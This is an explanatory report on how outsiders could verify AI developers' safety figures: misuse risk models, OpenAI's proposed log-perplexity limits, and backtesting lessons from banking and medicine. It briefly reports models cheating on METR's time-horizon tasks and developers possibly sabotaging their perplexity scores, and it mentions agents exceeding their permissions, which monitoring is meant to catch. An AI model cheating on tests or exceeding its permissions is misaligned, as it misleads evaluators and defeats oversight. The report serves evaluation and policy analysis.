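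Their source for the $500 billion gives a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since the added harm in their model is proportional to the baseline, the permitted access would be about 7.5% at the bottom of that range and 0.75% at the top. A developer that used only the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 could allow about 45%, though Anterola and colleagues warn that reported losses greatly understate the harm. If a developer published its access target without the baseline, readers could not tell which figure it had used.

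They propose a minimum threshold that doesn't depend on the dollar figures. A developer would need extra safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company network, in a fixed test with a fixed computing budget. No model had done so before 2026. GPT-5.5 then succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. The first success is easy to verify and hard to dispute, so a developer could defend this threshold without a risk model, although it would not show how much harm to expect. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number, whereas Righetti preferred to publish an estimate with a very wide range.

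### Turning safeguards into time

The risk models described so far estimate what people could do with a capable AI system. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) added the effect of safeguards by measuring how much time attackers need to get past them.

In their model, the chance of success depends on how long an attacker works, and attackers differ in how long they are willing to continue. Expected harm without AI is

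attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success,

where the average covers all the lengths of time that attackers might invest. The developer makes the same calculation with AI available and subtracts the first result from the second. Safeguards use up some of the attacker's time. Paid testers try to get around them, and the developer treats the hours they need as hours that an attacker could not spend on the weapon.

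Suppose, with invented numbers, that every attacker gives up after 12 weeks. Their chance of success by then is 3% without AI and 10% with an unprotected model. If getting around the safeguards takes 4 of the 12 weeks, the attacker has only 8 weeks for useful work, and the chance of success with AI falls to, say, 4%. The safeguards have reduced the model's contribution from 7 percentage points to 1. A developer that could tolerate 1 point could then derive its safeguard threshold, which is that testers must need at least 4 weeks to get around the safeguards.

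Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions and admit that some are false, but they think a developer could adjust each one to be conservative. For example, they hold the number of attempts constant, whereas Righetti doubles novices' willingness to try. They call their example a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and advise caution where a safety case is sensitive to its details. They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none.

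The strongest case for that view is that a model can rank options even when its totals are wrong. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) presents another threat score, which it describes as accurate only to an order of magnitude. It argues that the score is still reliable for comparing safety measures because the score rises whenever the threat rises. A developer could use such a score to choose between two safeguards, but would need much better inputs to show that the remaining risk was acceptable.

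### From a test score to a chance of success

Each of these models requires an estimate of how likely an attacker is to succeed, which AI tests don't measure directly. Ho and Berg argue that test scores are only weakly connected to that likelihood because the tests leave out so much of the real task, so a high score is inconclusive even when a low one is reassuring.

Some tests don't closely resemble the task. In one that Ho and Berg examined, the designers inserted errors into published laboratory protocols and asked the model to find them, but an attacker could look up the correct protocol. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test much more informative because its questions concern practical problems whose answers are hard to find online.

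Sceptics also point to obstacles that a written test can't include, such as the need for manual skill and access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept that most company tests barely cover these, but they doubt that the obstacles are decisive, because virologists don't seem to consider manual skill much more important than other difficulties and many people already have access to laboratories.

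Laboratory trials only partly close the gap. They can overstate real uplift if the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would have to obtain, as Active Site did with laboratory materials. They can also understate it, because a determined attacker may work for much longer than eight weeks.

When a developer publishes a risk model, the step from score to probability deserves the closest reading. Righetti handles this step fairly cautiously, using the laboratory trial only for the chance of making the virus and estimating the rest of the attack separately.

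### Regulators that do their own calculations

In some industries, a regulator has already rebuilt the company's risk model, so the public doesn't have to. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps its own computer models, called Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models, of how accidents could develop at the country's operating nuclear power plants. The plants' operators have separate models.

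When inspectors find a fault, such as a backup pump that would not have started, the commission's analysts can enter it into their model and estimate how much it raised the annual chance of damage to the reactor core. The commission publishes the thresholds for its response. An increase of less than one in a million a year falls into the lowest category, and an increase of more than one in 10,000 falls into the highest. An operator that gets a different estimate can present its own analysis, and the two sides can trace the disagreement to particular assumptions.

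Companies seeking US approval for a new medicine run the trials and give the Food and Drug Administration the data for individual patients along with their conclusions. The agency's statisticians can repeat the main analysis and try alternatives, such as a different way of counting patients who dropped out. For approved drugs, the agency publishes much of its reviewers' reasoning, with confidential material removed.

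An AI regulator would find the nuclear approach harder to copy. Engineers have decades of records on how often pumps and valves fail, while a model of AI-assisted bioterrorism depends largely on judgement. Still, a regulator, unlike a developer, could apply the same baseline to every company and see which thresholds allow the most added risk.

Reanalysing trial data would be much easier. The Claude Opus 4 trial involved fewer than 40 people, and a list of their scores contains nothing that would help anyone make a weapon. With that list, a regulator could find out what Anthropic's "±" meant, calculate the uplift with and without outliers, and check how far the result depended on a few people in the control group.

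## Checking a measure that only the developer can compute

A regulator who had the individual scores from the Claude Opus 4 trial could redo Anthropic's arithmetic in an afternoon. Log-perplexity is harder to check because calculating it requires both a model and a test text, and the developer usually holds both.

OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits on 22 November 2026. If developers adopt them, somebody will have to establish how close each company is to the limit.

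### From probabilities to a score

A language model works through a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To score the model, the tester takes the probability p that it assigned to each token that actually came next, and averages the logarithms:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

If a model gives the two tokens of a short text probabilities of 50% and 25%, the natural logarithms are −0.69 and −1.39, and the log-perplexity is the negative of their average, 1.04. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0. Perplexity is e raised to the log-perplexity, here about 2.8, which is equivalent to the uncertainty of choosing among 2.8 equally likely options for each token.

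OpenAI uses the measure on base models, which have learned to predict a huge body of text (pretraining) but have not had the later training that turns them into assistants or reasoning models. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code that the company keeps out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

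OpenAI matched several scores with abilities that appeared at about the same time. For each score, the middle column shows the geometric average of the probabilities a model assigned to the correct tokens, assuming the score uses natural logarithms.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: productive step-by-step reasoning |
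| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

### A proposal without a limit

Pachocki did not propose a value for the limit. He expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but writes that he doesn't know what they will be and that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also concedes that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at the earlier scores. His range is therefore extrapolated from a few past cases in which new abilities coincided with particular scores. thezvi doubts how much these cases prove, since nearly everything about AI models has been improving over time and any steadily falling number would coincide with new abilities.

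The milestone developers would have to reach before exceeding the limit is just as undefined. Pachocki's only example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), Reuters noted that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. In a follow-up statement, OpenAI called perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and wrote that the first threshold should depend on how well developers can monitor their models, but it still gave no number.

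### Four weaknesses

Pachocki lists four problems with using perplexity as a shared measure:

- Developers use different test texts and train on different mixtures of data, so their scores are hard to compare.
- The score does not correspond to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress made after pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their perplexity.
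- Nobody knows the lowest achievable score, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable.

The third weakness is the most serious for a safety limit, and OpenAI's own figures show how large it can be. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came out almost three years apart, but thezvi points out that their scores differ little. Over the same period, the length of programming task a model could complete, measured by how long a person would need, rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, according to Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. A limit based only on log-perplexity would have reflected almost none of that increase. OpenAI also proposes to use "other measurements", but it hasn't named them.

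The distance from a score to a limit is hard to interpret because the lowest possible score is unknown. A fall from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error if the lowest possible score were 0.60, but only about a sixth if it were 0.30.

Differences in training data affect comparisons within one company as well as between companies. A developer that adds more code to its training data will probably get a better score on a code test, even if the model hasn't improved at anything else. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of data and methods from 2019 to 2025. They compared the models on ten benchmarks instead of by their loss on a fixed text, because the training data varied. In their experiments, better data improved efficiency 12-fold and better models 3.7-fold. If the same is true of OpenAI's far larger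 models, changes in the data account for a large part of the company's curve.

### Why researchers welcomed the figures

Despite these problems, many researchers welcomed the numbers. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, called the release "great and rare transparency", since outsiders had been arguing for years about whether pretraining had stopped improving. Ajeya Cotra of METR described perplexity as a natural measure to track and to base limits on. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus was unsure that it was exactly the right measure, but preferred it to a limit on computing power alone, which would miss the gains developers keep making with the same amount of computing. Those gains would show up as lower loss.

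thezvi, who collected these reactions, urged Anthropic and Google to publish their own scores even if nobody could compare them between companies at first, because the path of one company's models over time is already informative. He acknowledged that securities law might make this difficult for Anthropic until mid-December, after its stock market listing.

### The steep fall since February 2026

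OpenAI's log-perplexity began falling roughly seven times as fast in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published scores and found a decline of about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards. A regulator would want to know which rate to expect, because log-perplexity would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months at the new rate and in nearly three years at the old one.

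The change may have an unexciting explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI also attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and less to AI automating the work. If gw is right, the fall may slow once the backlog is used up, though OpenAI adds that AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models.

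Some of the change may come from how the scores are measured. OpenAI switched to a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the published scores may not correct for this. The new tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, so it can cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which are each harder to predict. If it needed 5% fewer tokens for OpenAI's code, GPT-4's 0.91 would equal about 0.96 on the new scale. The later models would then have improved by 0.05 more than the graph shows, which is over two years of progress at the old rate. The early line would therefore be too flat, and the factor of seven too large. The switch would not explain the fall since February unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

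According to thezvi, the philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. thezvi thinks this is possible but unlikely, and adds that OpenAI admits the held-out text is small. All the models are tested on the same text, so the effect of a lucky or unlucky choice should partly cancel out when they are compared. But with a small sample, a few unusual files could still change the result, for example if newer models had seen similar code elsewhere.

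### Changing the unit

Some of these doubts disappear if developers report loss per byte of text instead of loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, argues that an unadjusted comparison would make Anthropic's models look closer to any limit than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's tokenizer produces many more tokens per word. Several OpenAI employees replied that they weren't making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy.

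The adjustment is indeed simple. Here is an invented example with a text of 1,000 bytes:

| | Tokens | Loss per token | Total loss | Loss per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 250 | 0.80 | 200 | 0.200 |
| Company B | 320 | 0.65 | 208 | 0.208 |

Company B appears to be well past a limit of 0.70 per token, and Company A appears to be nowhere near it. But Company A's model predicts the text slightly better. (Researchers usually divide the loss per byte by ln 2, about 0.693, to express it in bits. That gives 0.289 bits per byte for Company A and 0.300 for Company B.)

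Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* uses bits per byte to compare Magic's models with open-weight models, which anyone can download. One of the comparisons is on private code, so readers can't repeat it, even though the unit is the same for all the models.

### A shared test text

If all developers used one public text, outsiders could score any open-weight base model themselves. For closed models, they would still rely on the developer's figure, but everyone would know which text it was computed on.

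A development limit gives a company an incentive to score badly, because a good score brings it closer to having to stop. With most public tests, the worry is the opposite, that leaked questions will inflate the model's score. To lower its score, a developer could remove everything resembling the test text from its training data. Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, thought it would surely be easy to raise perplexity with only a trivial loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim answered that most other plausible measures would be easier to game, but agreed that a developer could do this if it deliberately sabotaged its score on a particular text.

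One way to raise a model's loss without changing its best guesses is to make it less confident. If a model's first choice is always right, its loss is 0.11 when it gives that choice a probability of 90%, and 0.51 when it gives it 60%. An evaluator who has the model's full probabilities can undo the simplest version of this by rescaling the model's confidence across a range of settings and recording the lowest loss.

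An independent body could instead hold a secret text, so that developers could not prepare for it. But a developer is unlikely to hand over its base model, and the text is no longer secret once the body sends it to the developer's servers. The body could keep a large reserve of text and use a new portion each time, if it also ran older models on each new portion to keep the results comparable. It would still have to trust that the developer had connected the right model.

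Microsoft has come closest to trying a shared text. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, announced that the MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test, as IT之家's *微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议* reported. He described the result as "in the same ballpark" as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and had permission to use the test, which Suleyman described as a special case. Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI, so its access is not a template for independent verification.

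The result was still useful. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that in October, Suleyman cited a confidential comparison when he told employees that Microsoft had a "stronger" base model than the one behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Five weeks later, he described Microsoft's model as "in the same ballpark". He may have been describing different tests or different versions of the model, but outsiders can compare only the later claim with published figures.

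### Running the test on site

An evaluator working inside the company could use the developer's text and models without taking either away. For OpenAI's figures, such an evaluator could recalculate all 13 scores and publish a few facts that reveal nothing about the code:

- the size of the test text in bytes and in tokens, and each model's loss per byte
- how far the scores move when some of the files are left out at random
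- whether any model trained on related code from the same company
- how much of the test text was itself written by AI, since a model may find such code easier to predict
- the score of a well-known open-weight model on the same text, as a reference point

Even then, the public may not see the numbers. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and saw a range of pretraining measurements. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's summary, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

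Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, strongly suspects that the unredacted report includes perplexity scores for Anthropic's models, though he has no inside information. He argues that such figures can't be too commercially sensitive to release, since OpenAI chose to publish them.

### How much a scoring rule can hide

An evaluator with the right model and test can still get very different results depending on the scoring rule. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

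Treating a successful cheat as a failure lowers the estimate, and treating it as a success raises it. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. For comparison, METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, a 13-fold range that Lee used to show how noisy these estimates had become. They are noisy partly because the strongest models now solve some of the hardest tasks in the set. With few failures left, how an evaluator classifies a handful of attempts can change the estimate a lot.

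If a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a horizon above 40 hours, it could have honestly reported GPT-5.6 Sol as either above or below the threshold, depending on how it scored cheating. The right scoring rule depends on the claim. Cheating should count as failure when the claim is about how much ordinary work the model can do, because a customer who wants working software gets nothing from a trick that fools the test. That rule could be too lenient for a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous, since finding a way around a test also takes skill.

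Readers know about the 24-fold difference only because METR published its counting rule and the alternatives. Log-perplexity requires fewer judgements, but a tester still has to decide, for example, how much of the preceding code the model sees before each prediction. More context usually lowers the loss, so a company could change its score while using the same model and text.

### Anthropic's automation index

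Anthropic's index of automated AI research is harder to check than log-perplexity because it depends on a judgement about each piece of work. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

Log-perplexity has one correct value once a tester has fixed the model, text and settings, but two careful people could disagree about who led a research project. A model rating the work might give Claude too much or too little credit. If Anthropic changed the rating model or its instructions between months, the index could rise even if the work stayed the same.

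METR, an outside group, estimated something related, the pace of capability progress at Anthropic. It concluded that this pace had about doubled, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the acceleration, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That supports Anthropic's broad claim but does not confirm the 26%. If Claude had taken over 26% of the work, done it instantly and changed nothing else, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Claude presumably also speeds up work that people lead, so the two results don't conflict, but the index is a poor guide to the speed of research.

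An on-site evaluator could check the index without describing any project. People who had not seen the model's ratings could rate a random sample of the work, and the evaluator could publish how often their ratings matched the model's. The evaluator could also re-rate the February work with the rating model used in August. If the February figure stayed below 1%, the rise was probably not caused by a change in the rating model.

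## Testing an unexplained formula by its results

If a weather service puts the chance of a flood at 1% every day for a year, and the river floods on thirty of those days, the forecasts are wrong. Anyone can see that without reading the service's equations. Comparing predictions with what happened is called a backtest, and it works on any private formula whose predictions people can later check.

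Bank regulators have relied on backtests since the 1990s. Large banks use their own models to estimate how much they could lose, and these estimates help determine how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they must hold. Regulators approve and inspect the models, but outsiders can't see them, and a bank saves money whenever its model gives a lower estimate.

### Counting exceptions

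The main test applies to value-at-risk, a bank's daily forecast of its trading losses. A value-at-risk of €10 million at 99% confidence means the bank expects to lose more than €10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, part of the global standards written by central banks and bank regulators, requires the bank to compare these forecasts with its results over 250 trading days, about a year. A day on which the loss exceeds the forecast is called an exception, and a correct model should produce 2.5 exceptions a year on average.

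The bank counts exceptions twice, once with its actual results and once with the results it would have had if its positions hadn't changed since the previous evening. The higher count applies. If the bank has no forecast or result for a day, that day counts as an exception, so losing data can't improve the record.

Supervisors then place the model in a green, amber or red zone. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains how the Committee chose the boundaries. If a model is correct and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions is

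C(250, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick k days out of 250. The chance of no exceptions at all, for example, is 0.99²⁵⁰, or 8.1%. The table compares a correct model with two that are too optimistic. Coverage is the share of days on which the loss stays within the forecast.

| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Capital multiplier | Chance with a correct model (99% coverage) | Chance with 98% coverage | Chance with 97% coverage |
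|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Green | 1.50 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| 5 to 9 | Amber | 1.70 to 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| 10 or more | Red | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

A correct model therefore leaves the green zone by chance about one year in nine. A model with 98% coverage has twice as many bad days as it should, yet it stays in the green zone almost half the time. The Committee acknowledged that no single cut-off keeps both kinds of error low, so it created a middle zone where supervisors ask for more information.

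The multiplier scales the bank's modelled capital requirement for trading risk. Its first step, from 1.50 to 1.70, is easy to reconstruct. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the forecast covers losses on 98% of days. If losses follow a normal distribution, the forecast has to rise by about 13% to reach 99%, and 1.50 times 1.13 is 1.70. Very large losses are more common in real markets than a normal distribution implies, and the Committee took that into account when it set the steps. In the red zone, the supervisor raises the multiplier to 2.00 or bans the model.

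A longer record would separate good models from bad ones more reliably. Over 1,000 days, a correct model would have about 10 exceptions and the 98% model about 20. Flagging any model with 16 or more exceptions would wrongly flag the correct model about 5% of the time and miss the 98% model about 15% of the time. But 1,000 trading days is four years, and by then the bank has probably changed both its model and its portfolio.

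The test also doesn't account for the size of a loss. If the forecast is €10 million, a loss of €11 million and a loss of €1 billion each count as one exception.

Individual trading desks face looser limits. A desk loses the right to use its model after more than 12 exceptions in a year at 99% confidence, or more than 30 at 97.5%. A model with 95% coverage has five times as many exceptions as it should at 99% confidence, but it would still meet the limit of 12 slightly more than half the time. Desks must therefore pass another test, in which the bank compares the daily profits and losses in the risk model with those from its main pricing system. If the correlation is below 0.7, the desk can't use the model. This test can expose a model that leaves out an important source of risk, even in a year without exceptions.

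### Seventeen banks, one portfolio

A backtest can't show whether two banks would give the same answer for the same risk, because each bank has its own portfolio. In 2012 the Basel Committee began giving banks identical hypothetical portfolios and asking each bank to run its own model on them.

Fifteen banks took part in the first exercise. According to the Basel Committee's *Report on the regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets for market risk* (2013), the multipliers that national supervisors applied accounted for about a quarter of the variation between banks' results for a diversified portfolio. Supervisors typically didn't disclose these decisions, so regulators were responsible for some of what investors couldn't see.

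The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013) describes a larger exercise in which 17 banks from nine countries modelled the same positions. For the broadest portfolio, the banks' models implied capital requirements from €6.3 million to €19.7 million, with a median of €15.3 million, so the highest requirement was about three times the lowest.

Some of the spread came from ordinary modelling choices, such as how many years of market data to use. When the Committee recalculated the value-at-risk figures with the same settings for three of these choices, the variation fell by about a third. Banks also disagreed about how far gains on some positions would offset losses on others. On the broadest portfolio, allowing for these offsets reduced the total risk by between 60% and 87%, depending on the bank. If the separate risks added up to €100 million, one bank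 would count €40 million and another €13 million.

A supervisor who saw only the €6.3 million would have no particular reason to question it, but the median of €15.3 million makes it an obvious place to start asking questions. The exercise can't show which bank was right, and the Committee did not try to judge that. All 17 banks could share a mistake. The Committee also wanted some variety to remain, because banks with identical models might all react to a crisis in the same way.

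The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency of risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2013) describes a similar exercise on loans, in which 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others but not on how risky they were. For outlier banks, the disagreement could move a reported capital ratio of 10% by as much as two percentage points in either direction. The Committee thought one cause might be a lack of data, since these borrowers rarely default. Experts on AI misuse have even less data, so they too might agree on which of two models is more dangerous without agreeing on where to put a limit.

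### The output floor

Regulators had also tried examining the models more closely. Between 2016 and 2021, the European Central Bank reviewed banks' internal models and made more than 5,000 findings. The review raised risk-weighted assets under those models by about 12%, or €275 billion. Capital requirements are a percentage of risk-weighted assets, which are a bank's assets adjusted for risk. Large unexplained differences between banks remained, according to *Do not blame Basel* (Arnal and Lannoo, 2026).

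The Basel Committee's answer, agreed in 2017, was to limit how much difference a private model can make. Regulators publish a standard method that any bank can apply. The bank then uses whichever is higher:

- the risk-weighted assets from the methods it has approval to use, including its own models
- 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets from the standard method.

In the Committee's example, a bank's own calculation gives 76 and the standard method gives 140. The floor is 72.5% of 140, so the bank must use 101.5. With a capital requirement of 8%, it needs capital of 8.12 instead of 6.08. The bank still benefits from its model, because the standard method alone would require 11.2. But the model can't reduce the standard result by more than 27.5%, however good its record is.

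Banks object that the standard method is crude. European banks lend to many companies that have no credit rating, and the method may give little weight to a bank's good evidence that such a company is safe. Arnal and Lannoo reply that the extra capital is small across the sector, and that there's no evidence that capital requirements have held back lending in the euro area. They also suspect that some banks object mainly because they are losing the advantage their models used to give them.

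A floor works only if the standard calculation is independent of the bank's own judgement. The 2013 exercise found that the floor for one complicated class of credit products relied on the banks' own estimates of default. The floors varied more than the results of the models they were supposed to limit.

By late 2026 the major jurisdictions had taken different paths. The European Union is phasing in the output floor, at 55% in 2026 and 72.5% from 2030, with special treatment for some loans until at least the end of 2032. In July the European Commission promised "clear proposals" to reform it. The Business Times' *Europe seeking ‘balance’ in review of capital rule ditched by US* reported that the EU's financial services commissioner, Maria Luís Albuquerque, played down abolishing the floor and hinted at more temporary relief. She expects legislative proposals by the end of March 2027. According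 to *Rewriting the output floor* (Walker, 2026), making the existing temporary relief permanent would give banks the biggest reduction by 2033 of the options under discussion.

The United Kingdom published its final rules in January and will apply them from 1 January 2027, although banks can keep their existing trading-risk models for another year, according to Eurofi's *Divergent global implementation of Basel 3* (2026).

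In March, US regulators proposed omitting the floor but also barring the largest banks from using private models for most credit and operational risk. Banks would keep the models mainly for trading risk, and Bloomberg Law's *US Twist on Bank Trading Rules Fuels Parity Demands in EU* (2026) reported that the floor would not apply there either. Without a floor, the backtest would matter more. The rule was not yet final on 17 November, when the ABA Banking Journal reported that a regulator had sent a joint capital rule for administrative review.

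### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives that its Chief Investment Office traded in London. The office's value-at-risk had helped push the whole bank over its limit for four days that January. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new model. A US Senate subcommittee found in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) that the switch cut the office's value-at-risk from $132 million to $66 million. In May the bank returned to the old model and corrected the office's average value-at-risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

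JPMorgan's own investigation, *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013), found that the new model ran on spreadsheets and that staff copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new values, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so the answer was always half what it should have been. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula should have given 10 ÷ 105, or 9.5%, but it would have given 10 ÷ 210, or 4.8%.

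The task force thought this had probably halved the model's volatility estimate and lowered the value-at-risk by an amount it couldn't determine. The error helped a growing position look acceptable, though it didn't force anyone to make the trades.

The modeller's intended formula was sound, so a reviewer who read only a description of it could have approved it. The model's results would have been a better guide. If a 99% forecast is half as large as it should be and losses follow a normal distribution, losses exceed the forecast on about 12% of days. That is about 30 days a year, or eight or nine in the roughly 70 trading days that JPMorgan used the model. The bank could also have run the model on past data before adopting it, but its internal reviewers required only limited backtesting.

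A backtest for the whole bank might have missed the problem, because other offices' gains can offset one office's losses. An AI developer that reports one average across many kinds of misuse could hide a weak safeguard in the same way.

### The Epic sepsis score

Epic, a company that makes patient-record software, sold hospitals a formula that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals used it, although Epic had published little about how it worked.

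Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis score. This is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) checked the score against 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital and got 0.63.

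At the hospital's alert level, the formula missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It still raised alerts in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients who developed sepsis. The hospital's doctors often noticed sepsis without the formula's alerts. The formula identified 183 patients with sepsis, 7% of all sepsis cases, whom the doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

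Epic objected that the researchers had not made the adjustments a hospital would make before relying on the score. That is a reasonable objection to the 67% miss rate, because a lower alert threshold would have caught more cases, though with more false alarms. But changing the threshold would not affect the AUC of 0.63, which depends only on how the formula ranks patients.

Part of the problem may have been that the score used doctors' actions, such as ordering antibiotics. A formula with that information can appear to predict sepsis when it is partly detecting that a doctor already suspects it. In a later study at the same hospital, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran and colleagues, 2024), the score did about as well as chance once the researchers excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to investigate.

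In 2022 Epic released a revised version, as STAT News reported that October. It relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more common definition of sepsis, and Epic advised each hospital to train the formula on its own patients first. Wong and colleagues had found the fault without Epic's formula, using only the scores and a record of what happened to the patients.

### When nothing has gone wrong

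The Michigan researchers had 2,552 cases of sepsis to count, but many safety claims concern events that have never happened. The fact that they haven't happened yet supports only a limited conclusion about them.

If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below p with 95% confidence, you need enough trials without a failure to bring that chance down to 5%, which is about 3 ÷ p trials (3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20).

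To support a claim that the failure rate is below one in a thousand, a tester therefore needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the number rises to about 4,700. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Supporting that target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) looked for ways around this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, taking the majority output, and multiplying the versions' individual failure rates. Multiplying the rates is valid only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that programs by different people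 tend to fail on the same inputs. Butler and Finelli concluded that confirming independence to the necessary precision would take as long as testing the whole system.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Suppose someone has no initial opinion about a system's failure rate, then sees it run for t hours without failing. Under one standard way of representing that ignorance, the chance that it survives another s hours is t ÷ (t + s). A year without failure then gives even odds of another year without failure, and only a 1 in 11 chance of ten more. Most people know something about a system before they test it, so these odds rarely apply. But anyone who is confident after a feasible test that a system will fail no more than once in a billion hours must have been nearly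 that confident beforehand, based on other evidence.

### AI safety numbers with a record

The miss rate of a safety classifier, a filter that blocks dangerous requests, is one of the easiest AI safety numbers to test. An evaluator can send the classifier requests it should block and count how many get through. Checking xAI's former limit, which was to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, would have taken only 59 independent questions if the model answered none of them. Checking a claimed miss rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000.

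The evaluator has to plant the requests, because a random sample of ordinary traffic reveals almost nothing about whether the filter works. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is dangerous, and an auditor reads 10,000 that the filter allowed. Even if the filter blocked nothing, the auditor would find no dangerous conversations about 90% of the time.

A measured miss rate applies only to the kinds of request in the test, because 3,000 rewordings of one question aren't 3,000 independent trials and real attackers keep trying until something works. As with the Epic score, a customer should repeat the test with its own users' languages and subjects before relying on the developer's figure.

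A developer can test a predicted incident rate against its logs. If it predicts that its AI agents will exceed their permissions in at most 1 of every 100,000 tasks, it should see no more than about 10 incidents in a million tasks. If it sees 25, the excess is far too large to attribute to chance. A count of five would support the prediction only if the monitoring works, since undetected incidents aren't counted. The developer can test the monitoring by staging incidents and recording how many it detects.

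Forecasts of test results are also easy to check. Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on its internal code from models trained with up to 10,000 times less computing power. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the prediction as accurate. Forecasts about people have been less successful. In the Active Site trial, forecasters expected AI to help novices considerably in the laboratory, and it did not. Anthropic's staff also made a checkable prediction when they said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not become a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher within three months.

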